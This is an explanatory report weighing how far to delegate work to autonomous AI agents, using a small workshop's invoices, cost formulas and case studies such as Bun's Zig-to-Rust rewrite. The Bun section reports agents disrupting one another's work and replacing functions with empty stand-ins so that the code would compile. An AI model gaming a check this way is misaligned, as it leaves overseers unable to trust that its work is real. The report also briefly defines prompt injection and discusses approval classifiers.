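# How Far to Delegate Tasks to Autonomous AI Agents: Benefits, Costs and Limits

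## What is handed over when an agent does a task

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, e-mail or a command line. While a chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier for a person to send, an agent can also send it, wait for the answer and act on it. Delegation means handing the execution of a task to a system while a person or firm stays responsible for the result. People delegated to clerks, contractors and machines long before AI agents. The new element is the range of work that one system will accept, which makes it harder to say how much someone has handed over.

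Suppose a furniture workshop with ten employees receives about 150 supplier invoices a month. Someone has to read each invoice, file it under the right account, query the supplier if the price differs from the order, and pay. The owner does this herself on Friday afternoons and would like to stop.

### Three systems for one pile of invoices

She could buy a narrow tool: a script, fixed workflow or single-purpose model that does one defined task. It would take each PDF from a mail folder, extract the supplier, date and total, and add a row to the accounts. It could not contact a supplier or move money, because it would not have been given the means. An invoice in an unfamiliar layout would produce an error message or, worse, an incorrect row.

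She could also buy an agent that handles the whole process. The payments company Tipalti describes its AP Agent (for accounts payable, the bills a firm owes) as one system that links invoice capture, coding to accounts, approval, payment and reconciliation. Unlike older automation, which followed predefined rules, the agent draws on each supplier's history, the ledger and company policy. This is Tipalti's own description, and it doesn't include error rates.

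Or she could use a general-purpose assistant, which takes many kinds of task in ordinary language and has access to many services. She types "sort out the bills and find out where the oak is", and the assistant works through her mailbox, bank account and order book. The two kinds of agent overlap, since Tipalti also sells a connection that lets general assistants such as Claude Enterprise reach its payment data.

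Definitions of "agent" vary widely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as any compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment. That definition would include the invoice reader if it contained a model. The narrower definition, which requires a goal and several steps towards it, distinguishes between the workshop's options.

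### Share, autonomy and functions

Suppose the owner tells a friend that she has automated more of her invoicing this year. She might mean any of three things.

She might mean that the machine does a larger share of the work. Last year her tool could read only typed invoices, about 60% of the pile, and this year's version reads handwritten ones as well and covers 95%. It holds the same permissions as before, and she still confirms every row. (Checking has to stay out of this count. Otherwise every change in supervision would look like a change in share.)

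Or she might mean autonomy, which is how much an agent does before it has to ask a person or a person checks its work. Her agent has done the same work with the same access in both years, preparing and sending every payment from one account. Last year she approved each payment, but this year she approves only those above $500 and reads the log on Fridays, so she no longer sees the smaller payments before the money leaves.

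Or the system may have more functions. A function is something an agent is able and allowed to do, such as read mail, send mail or pay, and a permission is the access right that makes it possible. While setting up the assistant, she also connected the staff calendar and the customer list because the screen offered them. The assistant needs neither for invoices. It does the same share of the invoice work, and she approves as many payments as before. But a mistake can now affect her staff and customers, and so can a prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

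Feng and colleagues give an example in which an agent with few tools has more autonomy than one with many. The first can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision, while the second keeps stopping for its user's feedback. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. The number of functions an agent can call is a cruder measure than agency, though the owner can find it on a settings page.

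Products already treat the quantities separately. Tipalti's customers choose which activities the agent handles independently and which need human approval, and they can later let it handle more independently without adding a function. Customers also distinguish between tracking bills and paying them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* reports a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses in which 31% wanted AI from their bank or other financial institution to track expenses and bills, while 21% wanted it to pay them. Among consumers the gap was narrower, 22% against 19%.

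### Degrees of automation, from undersea robots to AI agents

The idea that automation comes in degrees dates back to at least the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles equipped with mechanical arms and sensors. Fully autonomous robots for such work did not exist, and failure at depth was expensive. It was more practical to add modest computer help and leave planning and control with the operator, which raised the question of how much help to add.

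Their answer was a scale of ten levels. In its best-known form, the computer gives no help at the first level, offers options at the second, narrows them down at the third, and suggests one at the fourth. At the fifth it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At the seventh it acts first and then informs the person. At the eighth it informs the person only on request, and at the ninth only at its own discretion. At the tenth it acts and ignores the person.

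A single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and it treats a job as one block. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. In the workshop, a machine might read the invoices and match them against orders with almost no help, while the owner decides what to pay and makes the payment. In the words of the paper's abstract, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An owner who stops paying bills checks payments instead, which also takes time and attention.

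Feng and colleagues turned the scale round and defined each level by the role that remains for the user. Their own running example is a research assignment on the economic impact of generative AI. Applied to invoices, the five levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner works through the pile; the agent suggests an account or summarises a contract, and does nothing until she agrees |
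| 2 | Collaborator | Owner and agent agree on a plan and divide the invoices; she can take over any of them midway |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her preferences along the way; she comments but does not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a payment that needs her signature |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles everything; she can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

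The later *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk-based scheme for sorting the agents that firms build for themselves, adopts this framework's five roles and also traces its ideas back to Sheridan and Verplank. Role names can mean different things in other scales. One of the rival scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, uses "consultant" for the AI that a person calls on, rather than for the person.

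The central claim of Feng and colleagues is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. This seems right as far as it goes, but their proposed test measures how much autonomy an agent can handle, which depends heavily on capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the test then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. A developer may well grant more autonomy than the agent can handle. An autonomy level also describes the role the designer intended for the user. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

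Real products fit the levels only loosely. *Defining AI Agents* repeats an earlier finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Smith reports in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* on a pilot in which agents start and complete business payments without human authentication. The agent used by BILL, a billing company, has a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details and clear directions on what to pay and how. A single payment comes close to level 5, but the process as a whole does not, since the customer gave the directions and can presumably change them.

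### What a delegated task is worth

Whether a given degree of delegation pays depends on a short sum, which the owner can do for each kind of task:

*net value = value of the work saved − running cost − checking cost − (remaining error × loss if wrong)*

The value of the work saved is what the person's time would have cost, plus any gain from having the job done sooner or better. Running cost covers subscriptions, computing, and a share of the effort to set up and maintain the system. It may be a few cents for one invoice, but it can be much larger. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices. Checking cost is the time and money spent finding out whether the agent's work is right. Remaining error is the probability that a mistake survives whatever checking is done, and the loss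 if wrong is the total harm that mistake would cause.

How far to delegate a task depends a good deal on whether the action is reversible, meaning that someone can undo it with little effort or expense. Filing an invoice is reversible, but a bank transfer of $8,000 to the wrong account often is not. The example below assumes that the money cannot be recovered and that the owner's time is worth $30 an hour. Filing an invoice takes her four minutes, and checking a filed one takes one minute. Making the payment takes her six minutes, and properly checking the amount and account number takes four. The error rates are invented for illustration.

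| Per task | Filing, unchecked | Filing, checked | Payment, unchecked | Payment, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work saved | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Running cost | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Checking cost | $0.00 | $0.50 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Remaining error | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Loss if wrong | $5 | $5 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Net value | $1.70 | $1.40 | −$37.20 | $0.40 |

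The filing agent errs eight times as often as the payment agent, but it is better left unchecked, because even a perfect check would cost more than the mistakes it caught. For the payment, an error rate of one in 200 causes losses many times larger than the saving. Without a check, the agent would have to err less than about once in 2,900 payments to break even. With the check, the owner comes out 40 cents ahead, which hardly justifies the work of installation.

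That last result slightly understates the agent's value because it assumes that the owner never makes mistakes. If she misdirects one such payment in 2,000, her errors cost an average of $4 per payment, which the agent also saves her. A checked payment is then worth $4.40, but an unchecked one still loses $33.20.

The three quantities affect different terms in the sum. A larger share of machine work raises the value of the work saved. More autonomy lowers the checking cost and usually raises the remaining error. Additional functions can save more work, but they also raise the loss if wrong, since a system that can only file cannot lose $8,000. An owner who treats all three as "more automation" will find it hard to tell which term she has changed.

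### Agents in late 2026, and four answers

Agents in late 2026 finish many jobs of several hours on their own and fail at many others, and the kind of work matters about as much as its length. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success was 79% for monitoring model training and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. These are a company's internal estimates about AI research, so they apply only loosely to work such as bookkeeping. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements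 in November under a title that describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued where a machine can check the result, but that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that it completes at a stated success rate. Estimates range from about a work week on METR's tasks, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), down to 16 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's own work, according to Naam's adjusted reading in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

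People draw four different conclusions from such evidence and the workshop's invoices. Advocates of wide delegation would give all the invoices, and most other office work, to a general-purpose assistant and put the saved hours to better use. Those who prefer narrow tools would get a separate program for each defined job and give it only the permissions it needs. Supporters of partial automation would let a machine read and file the invoices while the owner handles queries and payments. Defenders of fixed limits would rule out certain actions, such as an unreviewed payment to a new account, however much time they save.

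## The case for delegating widely to general-purpose agents

Invoices arrive every week in much the same form, so several companies sell products that process them. Much of the workshop's other paperwork is less regular. The owner renews the van's insurance, reclaims duty on imported hinges, replaces a safety sheet when a varnish changes and books a stand at a trade fair. Each job comes up once or twice a year and has its own forms and website. Nobody sells a product for most of these jobs, and advocates of wide delegation would start by giving them to general-purpose agents.

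### 200 chores, twice a year each

Suppose there are 200 such chores, each taking 45 minutes and coming up twice a year. Doing them by hand takes the owner 300 hours a year, worth $9,000 at $30 an hour. Building and testing a separate program for each might take six hours, or 1,200 hours in all. Each program would save at most an hour and a half a year, so it would take at least four years to save the time spent building it. By then, some of the websites the programs rely on, such as the insurer's, will probably have changed.

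A general-purpose assistant needs only one setup, which might take 20 hours of connecting accounts and writing down preferences. After that, each chore takes five minutes to explain and ten to check. With 400 chores in the first year, the total is 120 hours, including setup. If computing costs a dollar per run, the owner ends up $5,000 ahead. The assistant can fail often and still save her money. When a check reveals a failure, she does the job herself, which takes 45 minutes, so the assistant could fail on 222 of the 400 runs before the saving disappeared.

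These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ten-minute check. Someone who sees a customs form twice a year may need half an hour to tell whether it is right, and that alone cuts the saving to $1,000. The 300 hours may also be too high a baseline. Small firms leave many such chores undone, and if nobody would have spent 45 minutes on a chore, getting it done is worth less than that much of their time.

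There is little direct evidence on rare chores. The closest comes from customer stories that Anthropic published to promote its coding agent, Claude Code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses the agent for security investigations, log audits and sorting documents, in bursts of about twenty minutes. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, all 550 employees have access. But the company encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating the most repeatable parts of their jobs, which are the opposite of rare chores.

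Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) by customers who build on its models. Software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field for more than a few percent. Counting calls overstates programming's share somewhat, because a coding job involves many of them. Still, in late 2025 and early 2026, when Anthropic collected the data, agents were not yet doing much of the miscellaneous office work on which this argument depends.

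### The price of waiting for approval

At 10 p.m. the owner asks her agent to compare oak prices from a dozen merchants. Twenty minutes later it asks whether to include merchants abroad, but she is asleep. When she replies at 7 a.m., it takes her five seconds, but the agent has waited eight hours and forty minutes. Counting only her attention would leave out that delay.

Running several agents in parallel makes the problem worse. Suppose each one works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of a person's time. One person can keep six agents busy, but has no time for other work. If each agent worked for 90 minutes between questions, the same person could keep 46 busy.

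Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before adopting. He uses Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) takes over most approvals. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

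Zhou's overnight agents try to improve a numerical score, so they can tell without him whether an experiment helped. Few of the workshop's chores have such a score. The enthusiasts also still check some actions themselves. Zhou goes back to approving actions by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. The Gusto engineer verifies each step when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, the manager of platform engineering has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Such messages are a large part of what the workshop owner would want to hand over.

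Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto-mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product and doesn't explain how it made the comparison. These users had also chosen the mode, and they might have shipped more anyway because they were already the heaviest users or had work that suited it. On August 14, a week after publishing the figure, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. That change would allow a fairer comparison, since many users then got the mode without asking for it.

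Taken at face value, the figure is also rather small compared with the ninefold increase in uninterrupted work. If both applied to the same users, approvals had been taking up a little over a fifth of the time behind each pull request, and auto mode did not speed up the rest. Pull requests also measure activity, which may or may not lead to a better product.

### What one task leaves behind for the next

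In March the assistant learns while chasing a late delivery that the oak merchant closes for the first two weeks of August, so in July it orders timber for a large table earlier than it otherwise would. A separate ordering program would not have had this information. Advocates expect this advantage to grow as the assistant takes on more chores, because the insurance renewal, the customs claim and the trade fair all draw on the same facts about the firm.

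Agents usually retain what they learn by writing notes to files and reading them in later sessions. At Garner Health, an agent explores the material it can access, saves its findings as context files next to the code, and tests its assumptions before it starts to build. It stops to ask a person when it needs information it cannot find.

This advantage is plausible, but Vorwerck reports no measurement of it. Shared notes also spread mistakes as readily as facts. If the assistant records the wrong closing dates, every later order will repeat the error. The assistant also needs continuing access to the mailbox, the order book and any other source of context, which adds to its functions.

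### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most impressive public example of wide delegation in 2026 is the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, which leaves the freeing of memory to the programmer, and it suffered from leaks and crashes. Rust rules out many of the mistakes that cause such problems before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents under his supervision translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May.

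Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then went through every data structure and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.

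About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He generally corrected the workflow rather than the code, and he spent most of the 11 days reading output and looking for problems. But the agents did not need constant supervision. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m. while the team got some sleep.

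Sumner merged the new code after it passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform. By his count, the new version fixed 128 bugs from the previous one and broke 19 things that had worked before, all since repaired. The 19 include only known cases. Others have confirmed parts of this account. The database company Prisma ran a test that leaked memory on the old version until usage passed 900 MiB at about the 96th round. On the Rust version, usage levelled off at about 118 MiB, even over 4,096 rounds. The developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. The translation reached ordinary users on August 20 as *Bun 1.4* (2026).

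Few other jobs would go this well. Bun's tests contain over a million individual checks and are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could be used on both versions. Willison considers that a crucial part of the success. Gergely adds that such a project needs a highly motivated engineer who knows the code, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Sumner's project had both. He also worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and used one of its models before release. There is also some dispute about the quality of the original code. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that early on Sumner moved fast and took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve. If he worked the same way on Bun, the old code was fairly easy to improve on.

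The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Gergely puts $165,000 at roughly one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company, so the agents cost about a third as much as the engineers would have. But Sumner also says that the team would never have spent that year and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The value of the translation therefore depends on how much a more stable Bun is worth, which may be more or less than three engineers' salaries.

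This Zig-to-Rust translation was huge, but it was like a rare chore in that nobody would build a translator to use only once. It is good evidence that agents can work in parallel and overnight. It does little to support the claim that they need almost no setup, because Sumner prepared the job thoroughly and kept repairing the process as it ran.

### Competitors who delegate more

Advocates also argue that an owner who accepts all this but still prefers to do her own paperwork won't have that choice in the long run, because a competitor who delegates more will work faster and charge less.

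Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, developed this argument against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could remain a "tool" that calculates the best action and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, while a person decides whether to carry it out. (The workshop's invoice reader is not a tool in this sense, because it writes to the accounts itself.)

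Gwern's economic objection rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As one step of a process gets faster, the steps that stay slow take up a growing share of the total time. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The better the software becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the supervisor, and at some point it may prefer software that is worse in several respects but faster or cheaper.

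People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the human opponent, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern also expects agents to be better at thinking, because an agent can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. An agent can also always decline to act and just give advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Most of the examples involve harmless actions such as selecting what to read. They are a good reason to let the workshop's assistant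 search the order book freely, but they don't show that it should be able to pay suppliers. Trading systems tend to have great autonomy within a short list of permitted actions.

Gwern concludes that users will systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fears of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop adoption, but argues that the pressure to adopt remains. Gwern also warns that removing people from fast systems is dangerous, citing Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before its staff could find the problem and intervene.

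Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, go further in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that agents able to replace human workers entirely are inevitable, because technologies appear soon after they become possible, whatever anyone intends. For example, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Societies can hold a technology back if something else does the job nearly as well, as coal and gas did for nuclear power, but they failed to hold back nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. Barnett and colleagues put labour-replacing AI in the same class as the weapons, because tools that only assist workers, such as a vacuum cleaner, still need a person in every room, while robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

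They treat human cloning as only an apparent exception, because it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. This answer makes the theory difficult to test, since they could say of any technology people have declined that its advantage would have come too slowly. The essay *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that its form can differ between societies, because the decisions of powerful people have so much influence.

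Mechanize has an obvious interest in the prediction. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that the company launched with the aim of automating all work, and the founders' essay ends by advertising for engineers. That interest doesn't make the founders wrong about incentives, and some of AI's fiercest critics agree with them. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* attributes the push towards agents to business sense and user demand.

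The more serious difficulty is timing, because an owner deciding about this year's paperwork learns little from where the economy may end up. Barnett and colleagues concede that AI will assist workers in the short run because its abilities are limited. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* likewise predicts that AI will soon write most code without immediately ending most programming jobs, much as compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) did not.

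Amdahl's law also limits how much pressure she is under. Her 150 invoices a month take ten minutes each, or 25 of the roughly 1,600 hours her ten employees work. A rival with a perfect, free invoice agent would save about 1.6% of its labour. The pressure is much stronger in a software company or a trading firm, where agents can take on the main work. It would also be stronger in the workshop if the same assistant handled quotes, design and purchasing as well, which is partly why advocates want wide delegation.

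### Do users hold their agents back?

Anthropic claims to have found a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people could get a good deal more value from current models just by delegating more to them.

Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the 99.9th percentile of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already do more than users asked of them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that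 take a person nearly five hours.

None of this quite establishes that users were too cautious. Anthropic acknowledges that the smooth growth could reflect larger tasks or improvements to the product, and the longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The models improved during the period the staff figures cover, which could explain both the successes and the fewer interventions. Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic warns that METR's five-hour figure comes from tests without real-world consequences.

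Test scores leave out the consequences of failure, which matter most to someone deciding how far to delegate. Suppose an agent costs $10 per attempt and completes a five-hour job worth $150 to its owner half the time. If failures are harmless and obvious at a glance, she gains $65 on average. If each failure also causes $200 of damage, she loses $35 on average. The agent's test score is the same in both cases, so delegating less than an agent can do isn't necessarily wasteful.

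Some of the gap may come from how companies are organized rather than from caution. The *‘tech economics’ directory* on Gwern's website offers an older explanation for slow gains from automation: companies have built their processes around people and must redesign them before they benefit from a new technology. An agent that can work for five hours is of limited use in an office where the next step has to wait days for a meeting, and more autonomy would not help until the office changed that process.

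A direct test would have randomly chosen users give agents more autonomy than they otherwise would, on work with real consequences, and measure both the damage and the output. Anthropic's figures on longer runs and fewer interventions come from Claude Code, where the work is overwhelmingly programming and people can run the result to see whether it works. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take considerable effort.

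## The case for narrow automated tools

A script that records an invoice correctly in March will record the same invoice the same way in November, but an agent may not, so someone has to keep checking the agent's work. Advocates of narrow tools prefer to do most of the checking once, before a tool goes into use, and accept that each tool does only one job.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the sequence of steps in advance, from agents, in which a model chooses the steps and tools as it goes. A workflow can still contain a model. In the workshop's invoice reader, a model could pick out the details of each invoice, while fixed code compares the total with the order and passes any mismatch to the owner. Nothing the model writes can change the sequence of steps or start a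 payment.

Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improved results. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. It also warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. Anthropic earns more when customers use its models more, so this advice ran somewhat against its interest. Agents have become far more capable since 2024, but recording an invoice is as well defined as it was then. Jason Bloomberg makes a similar point about payroll in SiliconANGLE's *Why AI agents might not be right for you* (2026), since each employee has one correct pay amount and the software should reach it every time. He would keep agents for problems such as planning around the weather, where the inputs keep changing and there may be no single right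 answer.

Exact repetition makes tests more informative. The owner has about 1,800 invoices that she filed by hand last year, so she can run a new script on all of them and compare every row. If the script gets them right, it will get them right again, and only invoices unlike these remain uncertain. She learns less from testing an agent this way, because it may treat the same invoice differently next time. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with Claude Opus 4.5 at the setting that should minimise randomness. The model's answers were reproducible 95% of the time, compared with 100% for programs it had written in advance. But a script with a mistake in its tax rule will also repeat that mistake on every invoice until someone notices.

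A narrow tool also needs few permissions. The invoice program can read one mail folder and add rows to one ledger, so an attacker has much less to misuse than with an assistant that can also send mail and make payments.

### Scripts and agents on the same task

The closest comparisons come from robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to click and type in other programs as a clerk would. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built an RPA script and a browser agent to take over a Brazilian physician's manual task of downloading her patients' mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. They ran both twice, a week apart, for the same 69 patients.

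Out of 456 decisions about whether to download an exam from the portal, the script got 5 wrong and the agent 16. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207. Computing cost 3 cents per report for the script and 19 cents for the agent.

The script and the agent also made different kinds of errors. All five of the script's errors were unwanted downloads, and Schulz and colleagues used the logs to trace them to a single fault, in which the script sometimes picked the wrong part of the page. They corrected it, and it did not recur in later tests. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and instructions were the same, and nobody has yet explained why. An owner can do little about unexplained errors like these except keep checking for them.

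The comparison favored the script in two ways. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model that was well behind the best ones by 2026, and a stronger model might have made fewer errors at a higher price. The portal's layout also stayed the same, so the comparison didn't test the agent's ability to adapt.

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared a commercial robotic process automation (RPA) program with an Anthropic agent that operates a computer through its screen. In one task, each had to copy the details of four invoices from a web page and scanned images into a file. The RPA program succeeded in all ten runs and took 20 seconds each time. The agent succeeded in six out of ten and took 203 seconds. With so few runs, the difference in success rates could be due to chance. The agent's model dates from May 2025, and newer ones would probably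 do better.

But the script took about four hours to build, while instructing the agent took 15 minutes. The builder spent half of the four hours studying text-recognition software and correcting a formatting mistake, which is fairly normal for a first tool of this kind. At $30 an hour, the extra 225 minutes cost $112.50. The agent's computing cost $0.28 a run, so counting only computing, the script would need 402 runs to pay for itself. But if cleaning up after a failed run takes someone ten minutes, the agent's 40% failure rate adds $2 to the average cost of a run, and the script pays for itself after 50 runs.

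### How many runs repay a script

The general rule follows from comparing two totals. After *n* runs, a tool has cost its build cost plus *n* times its cost per run, and an agent has cost *n* times its own cost per run. The tool becomes the cheaper choice once *n* exceeds

*break-even number of runs = build cost ÷ (agent's full cost per run − tool's full cost per run)*

The full cost of a run includes computing, checking and the expected loss from remaining errors. If the agent needs setting up for the job, the owner can subtract the setup cost from the cost of building the tool.

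Suppose she wants a system to read each invoice, match it with the order and record it. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Cost per invoice | Agent | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.30 | $0.01 |
| Checking | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Expected error | $0.40 | $0.00 |
| Exceptions handled by the owner | $0.00 | $0.20 |
| Full cost | $1.70 | $0.21 |

She spends two minutes checking each of the agent's entries, but one in a hundred still contains a mistake that costs her $40. The script stops on the 4% of invoices it cannot read or match, and she spends ten minutes on each. A programmer charges $600 to write and test the script.

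The script saves $1.49 per invoice, so it breaks even at the 403rd invoice, which takes less than three months at 150 invoices a month. If a coding agent writes the script for $60 ($10 for computing and $50 for 100 minutes of her own time), it breaks even at the 41st invoice, after just over a week.

Most of the saving comes from the checking she no longer does. If she didn't trust the tests and kept checking every row, the script would cost $1.21 per invoice and take 1,225 invoices to repay the $600. Computing accounts for only 18% of the agent's full cost. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) gives similar proportions for an agent that does a customer-service task in banking, where tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge for their models) make up 20 to 25% of variable costs and human oversight 70 to 75%.

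Several researchers have applied the same formula to tokens alone and found much earlier break-even points. Trooskens and colleagues used 9,600 tokens to generate a program that replaced calls of 552 tokens each, so the program made up for those tokens after about 17 runs. In *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026), designing a workflow uses only about 4% as many tokens as one full run by an agent. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) describes an experiment that converted agents' instructions into programs. On average, a single reuse saved at least as many tokens as the conversion used on 67 of 87 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on only 39 with the stronger Opus 4.8.

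Judging by these figures, writing a program often takes a model little more computing than doing the job a few times. The figures exclude the human work of specifying, testing and repairing the program, which accounts for $50 of the $60 in the workshop, and the human work of checking the agent. In the Brazilian test, the script saved about 16 cents of computing per report, so a $600 script would have to fetch 3,822 reports to recover its cost from that saving alone.

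### Cheaper models in place of scripts

An owner who wants to keep the agent could try to cut its computing bill by using a smaller model, as *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues. The paper counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. In 2025, that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

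Belcak and colleagues observe that people who build agents take a model that can discuss almost anything and use long instructions to confine it to a few repetitive tasks. A small model trained for those tasks should do as well, and serving one with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model that has learned a single output format is also less likely to return an answer that the surrounding code can't read, and developers can train it on examples from the agent's logs. The researchers would use small models by default and call a large one only where a task needs general reasoning or open conversation.

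A larger model of the same generation understands language better. This hardly matters for finding the date on an invoice, but it may matter when it is unclear whether a supplier's message announces a price increase.

Prices differ by a similar factor. In early July 2026, McKinsey put the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $0.20 and $1.25 for an older light model. At GPT-5.5's prices, the workshop agent's 30 cents would buy 48,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The same tokens would cost about a cent on the light model.

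The owner's decision barely changes, though. With the light model, the agent's full cost falls to $1.41 per invoice, and the script breaks even at 500 invoices instead of 403. If the light model makes a $40 mistake on one more invoice in a hundred, the expected loss rises by 40 cents per invoice, which is more than the 29 cents the model saves.

Large firms can go further and train a procedure into a small model. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) reports that this made conversations 128 times cheaper for a travel procedure and 462 times cheaper for a longer insurance one, compared with sending the whole procedure to a leading model at every turn. The savings covered the cost of training within 500 conversations. The calculation assumes a processor reserved at $2.50 an hour, which makes sense only with enough work to keep it busy. Running it all month would cost the workshop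 $1,800, or $12 per invoice.

### Exceptions and repairs

The main objections to narrow tools are that they fail on cases their builders did not foresee and that each new tool adds maintenance work.

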